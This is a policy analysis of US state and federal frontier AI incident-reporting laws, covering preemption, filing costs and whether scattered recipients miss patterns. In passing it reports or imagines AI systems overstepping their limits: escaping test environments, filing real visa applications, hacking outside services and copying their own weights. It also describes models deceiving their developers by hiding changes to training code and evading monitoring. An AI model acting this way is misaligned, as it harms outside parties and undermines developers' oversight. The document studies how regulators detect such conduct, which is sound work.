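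Illinois's duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Illinois would have already enacted those duties, but they would not yet be in effect. Even a court that accepted California's argument might therefore call them new.

Even under the reading most favorable to the states, the ban would freeze their laws. California could keep its 15-day deadline but couldn't shorten it to 72 hours, and the stronger safeguards that Governor Newsom announced in November would have to become law before the federal act did. The ban also covers regulations, so if New York's office found the internal-use summaries too vague to be useful, it probably couldn't write a rule requiring more detail.

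Congress could settle this by preempting state laws "whether adopted before or after" enactment, or by exempting those already in force. The sponsors may have preferred ambiguity because it let supporters of the state laws hope those laws would survive, but developers and states would then have to pay to litigate the question.

If existing state laws survived, their deeming provisions would finally have a federal standard to apply to. The bill has a 72-hour deadline, a 24-hour warning to law enforcement and a broad definition of an incident, so California and New York could designate it. Illinois also requires audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. The bill's annual audit checks whether a company follows its safety framework, and that framework must cover both subjects, so the bill might qualify there too. A developer that used all three provisions could file an incident report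 with the Under Secretary and send a copy to New York. It would still have to send California and New York their internal-use summaries.

### Internal-use summaries under section 9

A quarterly summary is not an incident report, so section 9 could cover it only under the area for disclosure about catastrophic risk. That area includes a developer's practices for managing risks from the "development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model. The list omits internal use, although the bill mentions it in many other places. The definition of "deploy" doesn't cover internal use either, because it requires making a model available to a third party.

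A state could therefore argue that Congress left it free to require these summaries. The argument is weakest when a company uses a model for AI research. If the model writes the code that trains its successor, the company is using it to develop another model, so the risk comes from "development" as well as internal use. The clause also covers disclosures about a model's capabilities when they relate to assessing catastrophic risk, and a company could hardly write a useful summary without discussing capabilities. The state would have a better case for requiring a summary about a model that handles the company's payroll, but that summary would be of little use in assessing catastrophic risk.

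### Attorneys general in place of the current recipients

Section 4 lets state attorneys general "opt in" to receive the reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, including internal-use summaries. Illinois's attorney general is the only one who receives reports under state law, and that office gets incident reports but not the summaries.

If section 9 displaced the state laws, access would move from one part of each state government to another. Some attorneys general would learn more than they do now. California's, for example, has no right under SB 53 to see internal-use summaries. But the state's emergency office would no longer receive reports directly about events it might have to respond to, such as an AI-run attack on a hospital network. The bill does not clearly forbid the attorney general from forwarding such a report, but it does not require it.

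The attorney general of any state could opt in, including those outside the three states with frontier laws, so although developers would have one recipient, many more offices might read their reports. The bill also exempts the verifiers' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests, but has no such exemption for incident reports or internal-use summaries. Existing exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would protect much of their content. Protection for copies held by state attorneys general would depend on each state's public records law and could vary from state to state.

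The bill also has a serious flaw in how the opt-in would start. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to the regulations" that the Under Secretary issues, but another section provides only that the Under Secretary "may" issue them. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for several other sets of rules but none for these, so the Under Secretary could keep every state waiting by not issuing them. An attorney general could sue, claiming that the act itself gives states the right to opt in, but would get no reports in the meantime. The bill also sets no deadline for passing reports to states that have opted in.

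Only a state attorney general who has opted in may sue to enforce the federal rule, and the state must normally notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing. The state can't sue while a suit by the U.S. Attorney General over the same violation is pending, and a later federal suit puts the state's case on hold. The state's case resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits, so a quick and lenient federal settlement might end the state's case.

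### A gap of up to 180 days

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect on the day the President signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to create the channel through which developers file.

If the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the federal reporting channel would be due by August 28. Suppose that in April a company discovered that a research model had secretly altered training code. If section 9 displaces existing laws, California, New York and Illinois could not enforce their reporting deadlines. The company would have a federal duty to report, but the channel for doing so might not exist yet. It might not have to tell any American government for months, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case it would have to warn law enforcement within 24 hours.

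The gap is longer for safety frameworks. California's law already requires them, but the federal act would not require developers to publish them until March 2028. Both gaps seem unintended, and the sponsors could close them by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, warns that the bill would displace state laws even though its own version "might not survive review". If a court struck down the federal reporting duty, it would have to decide whether section 9 fell too. The bill has no clause on this, and courts usually try to save as much of a statute as they can. Section 9 could therefore survive and stop states from requiring reports that federal law no longer required.

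### The competing drafts

Newer House proposals would make the federal rule a floor. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reporting. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The three released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan's revision, also dated November 19, makes the federal rule a floor too, a major change from the bill she introduced with Obernolte in July.

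*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a bill that would instead override state AI laws. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell whether they meant to replace state incident reports with federal ones or end them without a replacement.

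Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would override some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The backlash was partly about preemption, but safety advocates also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in part because the government would have to go to court before it could block a model.

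The table compares the proposals by their effect on state filing.

| Proposal | Recipient | State access | State enforcement | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors describe it | Under Secretary of Commerce | Attorneys general who opt in | Those attorneys general can enforce the federal rule | Ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, if "new" spares existing laws | Under Secretary and the current state offices | State filings, plus the opt-in | Existing state laws, plus the federal rule | Ceiling on later state laws |
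| SAFE AI Act and Trahan's November revision | A federal office, and any office a state chooses | States can require their own filings | States can enforce their own laws | Floor |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Ceiling, by press accounts |

A federal floor leaves state filing requirements in place. Developers would have to file the federal report in addition to the reports they already file, unless Congress or the states arranged for one report to count for several governments.

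### The arguments over preemption

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors mostly argue for uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". There are only three state laws so far, and they are nearly identical, so the patchwork is mostly a prediction, though not an unreasonable one given how quickly the third law followed the second.

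Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued instead that incidents like one that had just occurred, in which an AI system escaped its developer's test environment, "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". That is a good argument for a federal reporting duty, but the bill keeps incident reports confidential and gives Congress only anonymized, aggregated information once a year. Her argument also doesn't justify removing the states' duty.

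OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed federal legislation. OpenAI wants a national law built on the state laws, and Anthropic's draft would override at least some state law. A company could reasonably support a single incident form and still oppose the outside verifiers, but the sponsors have offered the two together.

State officials do not oppose federal action in itself, as the September letter from 26 attorneys general showed. Resistance to preemption also comes from Republican states. MultiState reports that the White House has directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah to hold back on AI laws, and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The states' best argument is that they acted first and can amend a law faster than Congress can. Of the three states, New York rewrote its law within months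 of signing it.

Safety groups are split. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also had concerns about that draft, but in a statement on Capitol Releases she called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Part of the difference is that Haworth was judging a broad ban, while Purser was judging a bill that has strong federal duties and displaces fewer state laws.

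Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* takes a position between them. It objects to the remaining preemption and to the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees, like any member of the public, could report an incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing them for it. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same complaint. The problem is real, though smaller in California, where SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to federal authorities. Section 9 concerns disclosure "by a developer," so it shouldn't affect disclosure by the developer's staff. An engineer in a state without such a law would have much less protection.

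### Prospects after the November elections

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that neither Obernolte nor Trahan holds a leadership post on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would have to take up the bill. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee vote planned for before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one later.

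The Senate filibuster remains the main obstacle after the elections. Most bills need 60 votes to get past it, and neither party will have that many seats, so Jung's conclusion in June that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise still holds. The compromise would most likely be over the state laws. Republicans who want a single standard would have to accept stronger federal duties, and Democrats who want those duties would have to decide how much state authority to give up in exchange. Trahan's revision and Maloy's support for a floor suggest that the House is moving toward leaving states more authority, but the Senate negotiators could still insist on a ceiling.

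More ambitious bills have even less chance of passing for now. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes one that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry. Such a department would be an obvious place to file reports, but Congress hasn't yet agreed to create even an under secretary.

Beyer said in November that he and his co-sponsors were still seeking advice on their text, so a vote before January is very unlikely. New York's and Illinois's laws will therefore almost certainly take effect on schedule. On the standard quarterly timetable, large developers must send both states their first internal-use summaries by about the end of March 2027, probably before the new Congress has voted on any of the bills.

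## How much does filing the same report several times cost?

Nobody appears to have measured what a frontier developer spends on sending the same report to several governments. The available evidence suggests that sending an extra copy of a finished report costs very little and that comparing several sets of rules costs more. The largest expense is probably paying for several offices to read the same material.

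### What a company pays for once

Most of the work behind an incident report is finding out what happened. For the model that hid its changes to training code, six engineers might spend two weeks tracing those changes, a total of 480 hours. The company would need to do most of this work even if no law required a report, because it could not safely train its next model otherwise.

Sending a finished report to one more office might take two hours, during which someone fills in a short form, a lawyer approves it, and the company files a record. The rest of the work is determining what each law requires, including whether the event meets the law's definition and when the reporting period started.

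Suppose this legal work takes 15 hours for each different set of rules, and four offices in three states receive the report. Filing would take the company 8 hours in total either way, but the legal work would take 15 hours if all four offices applied the same rules and 60 if each had its own. The total, including the investigation, would rise only from 503 hours to 548. But the company has to do the extra legal work in the first 72 hours, and its lawyers can only do it by questioning the engineers who are trying to find out what the model did.

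Filing under the three state laws is much closer to the cheap case because they define an incident in the same way, so a company can mostly decide once whether an event qualifies. Industry lobbyists urged Illinois lawmakers to follow the other two states and create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This suggests that companies didn't expect a third copy of the same law to add much cost, although they may also have feared that Illinois would otherwise write something stricter.

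### How small differences add legal work

An early version of New York's law defined the companies it covered partly by how much they spent on training, so JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies at or near California's threshold to plan a separate assessment for New York. A later rewrite adopted California's thresholds, which removed most of that work.

Some differences between the states' requirements remain. The New York State Senate's text requires a safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law only requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two states require identical frameworks, but one written for California might be too vague for New York, and a lawyer has to reread it to find out.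 Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires large developers to put the risk summaries in their transparency reports into a machine-readable format.

A company can deal with both differences by writing one detailed, machine-readable document for all three states. It pays more when no single document or deadline satisfies them all, or when it discovers a difference late. Even specialists miss requirements in laws this similar. The comparison table in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows a state fee and a registration requirement only for Illinois, though New York's law has both. A developer that relied on the table could miss New York's January 1 deadline.

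### Evidence from cybersecurity

Companies have had to report cyberattacks under overlapping rules for much longer than they have had to file frontier AI reports, so cybersecurity offers the best evidence on what divergent rules cost. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, an inventory ordered by Congress. An interagency council compared the federal rules' definitions, deadlines and required contents. It counted 45 rules in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven proposed rules.

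Under such rules, a publicly traded bank could face three deadlines for the same incident, each starting at a different moment. It must notify its federal banking regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred, and tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. A bank licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services must also notify that department within 72 hours.

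The inventory counted federal rules, not the hours or dollars spent complying with them, and it left out state and foreign rules. Most of the 45 rules apply to particular industries, so no single company has to follow them all. The total is a better measure of how uncoordinated the federal government was than of a typical company's workload.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came closer to measuring conflict between rules in a 2020 study, *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States*. It compared the cybersecurity requirements that four federal agencies, including the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service, imposed on state agencies that handled their data. Between 49% and 79% of each federal agency's requirements set a specific value, such as the number of failed logins that locks a user out,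 that conflicted with another's. State security officers told the GAO that they spent staff time and money dealing with such differences.

The GAO studied security controls rather than incident reports, and the burden fell on state agencies rather than companies. Such conflicts can also be easy to resolve, since a state can often apply the strictest value everywhere. It is worrying, though, that all four bodies could draw on the same federal guidance and still set different values because they coordinated too little. The three frontier laws could come to differ in the same way.

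The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed cost estimate in 2024, when it proposed a rule requiring organizations in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The agency expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. It expected industry to spend more on learning what the rule required than on filing the reports.

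These figures are forecasts based on assumed hours and wages, and most of the organizations are far smaller than a frontier laboratory. If the proportions are similar for frontier AI, a company will spend more on reading a new state's law than on reporting to that state, and governments will spend nearly as much on receiving reports as companies spend on complying.

Industry's own figures are higher but harder to use. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, has said that many banks' chief information security officers spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners. That time covers far more than incident reports, and the group was arguing for lighter regulation.

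### A large developer's filings in one year

On the standard schedule, a large developer will make 13 or 14 scheduled filings a year under the three state laws from 2027, only four of them in California. The total will rise to 15 or 16 in 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

| Scheduled filing | California | New York | Illinois | Different documents to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use risk summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
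| Registration statement | 0 | 1 every two years | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Redacted audit report, from 2028 | 0 | 0 | 2 (agency and attorney general) | 1 |
| Total in 2027 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| Total from 2028 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 7 | 6 or 7 |

The table leaves out incident reports, which have no schedule, and documents that companies publish on their own websites. It also assumes that no company has to renew its registration statement early. A private laboratory that raises money often might have to renew more than once a year, because a new investor with a 5% stake would probably count as a material change in both New York and Illinois.

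The company can make the 12 summary filings with four documents. Government agencies already do something similar. For example, one annual report from California's housing department satisfies 23 other reporting mandates (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026, *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*).

The study also gives the closest figure to a measured cost for a short, regular report. One California agency's quarterly report on jet fuel takes 22 staff hours and costs $2,251. That figure is only a rough guide, because the same agency's other reports cost between $102 and $871,700 a year. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to write than a jet fuel report, so the estimate below uses 40 hours per summary, at $250 an hour for a mix of researchers and lawyers. It assumes that the company has already assessed the risk.

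| Task | Assumption | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and file the summaries in California | 4 summaries, 40 hours each | 160 | $40,000 |
| Keep up with California's law | 40 hours | 40 | $10,000 |
| **California alone** | | **200** | **$50,000** |
| Send the same summaries to New York and Illinois | 8 copies, 3 hours each | 24 | $6,000 |
| Register in New York and Illinois | 2 statements, 15 hours each | 30 | $7,500 |
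| Keep up with two more laws | 40 hours each | 80 | $20,000 |
| **Added by the other two states** | | **134** | **$33,500** |

These hours are assumptions, and a cautious company might spend several times as many. Still, copying accounts for only 24 of the 134 added hours. If New York and Illinois each wanted their own version of every summary, and each version took 20 hours instead of 3, the added work would double to 270 hours, or $67,500. Even five times that amount would be less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to file summaries.

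The estimate excludes Illinois's audit, which could easily cost more than everything in the table. No other state requires an audit, so it is an additional duty rather than a repeated filing. A federal law that replaced all three state laws might also require one.

### Paying several offices to read the same reports

There seems to be only one official cost estimate for a frontier reporting law, and it covers the government's costs. In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year of SB 53 and $2 million in each later year. The money would pay for eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and outside consultants. The department said it would need new funding to cover the cost.

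That estimate covers investigations and enforcement as well as reading reports. It also predates the final law. The August version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, but amendments on September 5 sent them to the Office of Emergency Services instead, as a later analysis from the California Legislature shows. No comparable figure for that office seems to be public.

If five large developers filed every quarter, a state office would receive 20 summaries a year, plus any incident reports. At roughly $2 million a year, the office would cost $100,000 per summary, leaving aside incident reports. The cost per summary is high because the office needs lawyers, analysts and secure systems whether it receives 20 documents or 200. New York and Illinois must also pay for similar expertise to read the same 20 documents. New York will have two teams, because the attorney general's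 new enforcement unit is separate from the office that receives the reports.

Developers will pay part of this through pro rata fees in New York and Illinois, and Illinois also lets its agency recover deficits from earlier years. Neither state seems to have published an amount. If each state's program cost $2 million a year and five companies split both costs equally, each company would pay $800,000 a year, more than 20 times the $33,500 of staff time estimated above. With ten companies, each would pay $400,000.

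For a company that wants to save money, the number of offices it has to fund probably matters more than having to file the same summary three times. A single federal office would cost less in total than several state ones, unless it needed a much larger staff. Whether the extra offices are worth the money depends on whether they notice anything that one office would miss.

Critics also doubt that states can handle the reports they already require. The best evidence for this is a study by Ho and colleagues, but it covers reports that government agencies must write, often for legislators, not reports that companies send to governments. The researchers used an AI tool to search the statutes of all 50 states, then looked for missing filings in California's database of agency reports. They estimated that agencies may never have filed about 30% of the state's recurring reports. The true share could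 be lower, because an agency may have finished a report without sending it to the office that keeps the database. The database also doesn't list every report that agencies owe.

This is weak evidence about whether AI companies will file, since large developers can be fined for not filing, while agencies usually can't be fined. It is more relevant to what the public will get, because all three state laws require the receiving office to write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and California's agencies often seem not to have delivered reports of this kind.

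Governments can also waste money by receiving reports that nobody reads carefully. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading a year of Maryland's agency reports would take between 140 and 558 hours. In San Francisco, a housing report overstated evictions by about 1,600, a 40% error, and no one noticed. Twenty frontier summaries a year would take much less time to read, but a state office would find it harder to hire people who could tell that a summary was wrong.

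### How strong is the patchwork argument?

Critics of a patchwork of state AI laws object partly to the cost of complying with many different rules. *AI Policy Contagion*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, counts more than 1,500 state bills connected with AI and warns of "costly, confusing, contradictory" mandates, but it gives no figure for the cost of frontier reporting. Its specific objection to California's and New York's frontier laws is that federal officials are better placed to judge the risks involved, an objection that would apply even if filing were free. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025.

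Winters and Weiland (2025) reply in *Debunking The Deregulators* that most bills fail. Of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, governors had signed 219 by August. A narrower tracker listed 56 bills that applied generally to private companies, and only six had passed. They wrote before California enacted SB 53, so their count includes none of the three frontier laws.

Neither side's totals are very informative about frontier reports. A state law on chatbots or pricing may well burden OpenAI, but it doesn't require a filing about internal use. Three laws do, but KPMG says that few companies may currently meet their thresholds, and these companies can afford the paperwork.

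The patchwork argument would be stronger if the three laws diverged. California plans to strengthen its safeguards, and New York's office can write its own rules, so the four summaries a year could eventually become 12 different ones. By the estimate above, that would add only about $34,000 a year in staff time. Different definitions of an incident would be a bigger problem, because a company would have to reconcile them during an emergency.

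### Companies near the threshold

The burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for companies that have just grown large enough to file. In the findings of its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in one calendar year owes summaries and fees in the next. From 2028, Illinois's audit duty starts 90 days after a company first qualifies as large.

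The fees could burden companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue the most. Neither New York's nor Illinois's law specifies whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on size. If the shares are equal, the illustrative $800,000 in fees would be 0.16% of revenue for one of these companies and almost nothing for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. KPMG thinks the number of covered companies could rise rapidly by 2030, which would reduce each company's share.

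Some much smaller companies may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether they are covered. Suppose a start-up adapts a free, downloadable model that another company trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power, or intend to. Illinois's definition omits that wording and counts the original training toward the model's total. The start-up is probably still exempt, because Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold, and the start-up used far less. But if it had $2 million in sales, a $10,000 legal opinion would cost it 0.5% of its revenue. For the smallest of the large developers, the $33,500 of added staff time would be less than 0.01% of revenue.

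## Do scattered recipients miss patterns that one office would see?

Scattered recipients can miss a pattern only when each gets just some of the reports. Under the three state laws, the offices mostly receive copies of the same reports, but American and European definitions differ enough that related incidents could still be reported to different offices.

A report may look minor until someone compares it with others. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, and the department processed none of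 them.

This incident means little on its own, but OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems in May, before the Hugging Face hack that summer. Someone who knew about both May events at the time could have asked every developer to check whether its models could reach outside systems. Such checks do find incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. But an earlier warning might not have been possible, because Anthropic may not have known about the May applications until much later.

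These events illustrate both the same failure at several companies and a series of small events before a larger one. A government might also want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research across the industry. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding covered only one company. An office would have to compare other companies' internal-use summaries to learn whether they are doing the same, because research can speed up without any incident occurring.

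### Four related incidents and three offices

Suppose one fault causes four incidents at different companies, and an office recognizes the pattern once it has three related reports. An office that receives all four reports will notice the pattern. Now suppose each report goes to only one of three offices, chosen at random, and the offices don't talk to each other.

Each of the four reports can go to any of three offices, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely ways to distribute them. A particular office gets all four in one of these ways. It gets exactly three in eight ways, because any one of the four reports could go to either of the other two offices instead. That makes nine ways for each office and 27 for all three, since two offices can't both have three of the four reports. The probability that some office notices is therefore 27/81, or one in three.

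If the companies send every report to all three offices, each office has all four and notices the pattern. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of incidents.

| Related incidents so far | Chance that some office has noticed if every office gets every report | Chance if each report goes to one of three offices at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% |
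| 6 | 100% | 88% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

With split filing, the first office to notice the pattern does so at about the fifth incident on average, instead of the third. So splitting mostly delays detection, and how much that matters depends on the fault. If the fault lets a model tamper with its successor's training, two more incidents could mean two more compromised models.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold of three. If two related reports were enough, some office would always notice, because with four reports and three offices, at least two reports must go to the same office. If an office needed all four, the chance that any office would notice would fall to 3 in 81, or about 4%. The calculation also assumes that readers never overlook a pattern in their own files. Real readers do, which is one reason to want more than one.

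It also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely as an office receives more reports. Suppose 12 unrelated incidents occur, each equally likely to be any of ten broad types. An office that received all 12 would find at least three of the same type about 81% of the time by chance. An office that received only four would find this less than 4% of the time. If the reports were detailed enough to separate 1,000 types instead of ten, the office with all 12 would find at least three of the same type only about 0.02% of the time. A single recipient therefore needs more detailed reports than each of several recipients would for its analysts to trust the patterns they find.

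### How current law would divide the reports

California's incident clause has no geographic limit, so Cal OES should get every incident report that New York gets, plus reports about models with no connection to New York. California is therefore already close to being a single recipient for incidents that meet the states' shared definition.

Definitions are the bigger problem. Suppose several companies use the same software tool to run AI agents, and a flaw in the tool lets models get around their developers' controls. Four incidents follow in which nobody is hurt, but the deception in the first two shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

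| Incident | Report to California? | Report to New York? | Report to the EU's AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model running partly in New York hides changes to training code | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model used only in California does the same | Yes | No | No |
| A model on sale in Europe openly copies its own weights to an outside server | No | No | Yes, if the developer signed the Code of Practice |
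| A model hides its actions during a test designed to provoke deception | No | No | No |

California would have two reports, and New York and the AI Office would have one each, so none of them would reach three. An office that received everything the companies filed would have three and would notice the pattern, but it would not learn of the fourth incident because no law requires a report on it.

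The Hugging Face hack divided recipients similarly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials said the hack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, who sponsored both, thinks the veto was a mistake.

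A single American recipient that used California's definition would have received no report of the hack either. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. This suggests that the narrow definitions did more to hide the pattern than the number of offices did.

Federal officials may soon have a broader view. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government, although none of the state laws seems to cover them. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior War Department official, to work out how they should do so, Hoefer reports. Congress has passed no law to back the demand, and the process wouldn't by itself give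 federal officials the reports that states hold.

Any system that relies on reports from frontier developers would miss some patterns. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals used such a worm, the company that trained the model might not know about it. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with less powerful models as well, and New York's law has no such clause. A victim could report the attack as a member of the public, but no state office would have to review the report.

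### What each state may send to other governments

If the offices could exchange reports freely, split filing would matter much less. Only New York has clear authority to do that.

California's attorney general or Cal OES may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same list. "Appropriate state agencies" could be read to include New York's regulator, but California and Illinois lawmakers probably meant their own agencies. Neither law expressly forbids sending a report to another state, but courts often treat a list like this as complete, so a cautious official would hesitate to do it.

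*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets New York's office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The phrase isn't limited to American governments, so the office could apparently send a report to officials in Sacramento, Washington or Brussels. New York's office has the most freedom to share incident reports, but it will probably have fewer of them than California.

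| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it send incident reports to the federal government? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it send incident reports to another state? | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| May it send internal-use summaries to either? | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| How must it treat risks to trade secrets and security when sharing? | Must strongly consider them | May consider them | Must strongly consider them |
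| First annual report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Required contents of that report | Anonymized, aggregated information on incidents | The same, plus anything the office considers relevant to model safety and any recommended changes to the law | Same as New York |

The restrictions on internal-use summaries matter most for tracking AI research. California and Illinois must limit access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know", which probably excludes federal analysts. The laws don't say that these personnel must work for the state, but each has a separate clause on what the state may send to outside recipients, and neither clause mentions the summaries. A federal official who wants to compare summaries would do better to ask New York or the companies. New York's set may be incomplete, though, because its law doesn't cover a model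 that a company develops and uses entirely in another state.

Officials who share a report must also consider who can obtain it afterward. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public records law, but it can't exempt them from another government's. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section", which might not include a copy from New York. Illinois protects any incident report submitted to its agency or attorney general, so a copy would probably be protected there. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if a confidentiality arrangement is in place.

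None of the three laws requires an office to send anything to another government, or even to ask whether another office has seen something similar. In the four-incident example, California could forward both of its reports to Washington, but federal officials would still need the third from Brussels.

### What the annual summaries will leave out

The annual reports are the only regular account of incidents that the laws require to be made public, and they will be a poor way to spot patterns. Suppose California's report includes four incidents in which models deceived their developers. Four companies could have had one incident each, which might point to a shared fault, or one company could have had all four, which would suggest that its controls are weak. Because the companies' names are removed, readers can't tell which happened unless the office adds an explanation.

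With so few frontier developers, any extra detail might identify one of them, so the offices have a reason to stay vague. They must also leave out information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. That rule could easily cover how a model evaded monitoring, which is the detail another developer would most need when checking for the same problem.

Readers won't be able to add up the states' totals either, because many incidents will be counted by more than one state. The reports will also come late. An incident that Cal OES reviews in February 2027 might not appear in a report until January 2028, and by then the developer may have used the model that caused it to help train several more. New York and Illinois could use their wider discretion to describe a pattern in words, including one they find in internal-use summaries, but they aren't required to look for one.

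### PulseNet and outbreaks that crossed state lines

Food poisoning provides the best evidence that pooling works. If a contaminated batch of food makes three people ill in each of ten states, the cases in each state look like ordinary background illness. PulseNet, a network of public laboratories, adds a DNA "fingerprint" of each bacterial sample to a shared database, where a match between patients in different states suggests a common source.

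The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several state health department laboratories set up PulseNet. It began in 1996 with 10 laboratories tracking one type of *E. coli*, and by 2001 it included 46 state laboratories (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, *PulseNet*, 2001). It came to identify about 1,750 clusters of illness a year, and about 250 of them, or one in seven, were in more than one state (Food Safety News, *Researchers say PulseNet reaches far beyond outbreak control*, 2016).

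In 2016 a team led by Robert Scharff of Ohio State University and Craig Hedberg of the University of Minnesota published an economic evaluation of PulseNet, using data from 1994 to 2009. The team used one model to compare states over time and estimate how far illness fell as laboratories uploaded more samples, and another to estimate how many illnesses PulseNet prevented by speeding up recalls of contaminated food.

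The first model estimated that PulseNet prevented about 276,000 illnesses a year, nearly all from *Salmonella*. Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet* puts the annual savings at $507 million in medical bills and lost productivity. Faster recalls prevented almost 20,000 more illnesses, saving another $37 million. Public health agencies spent $7.3 million a year on the system, so the estimated benefits were more than 70 times the cost.

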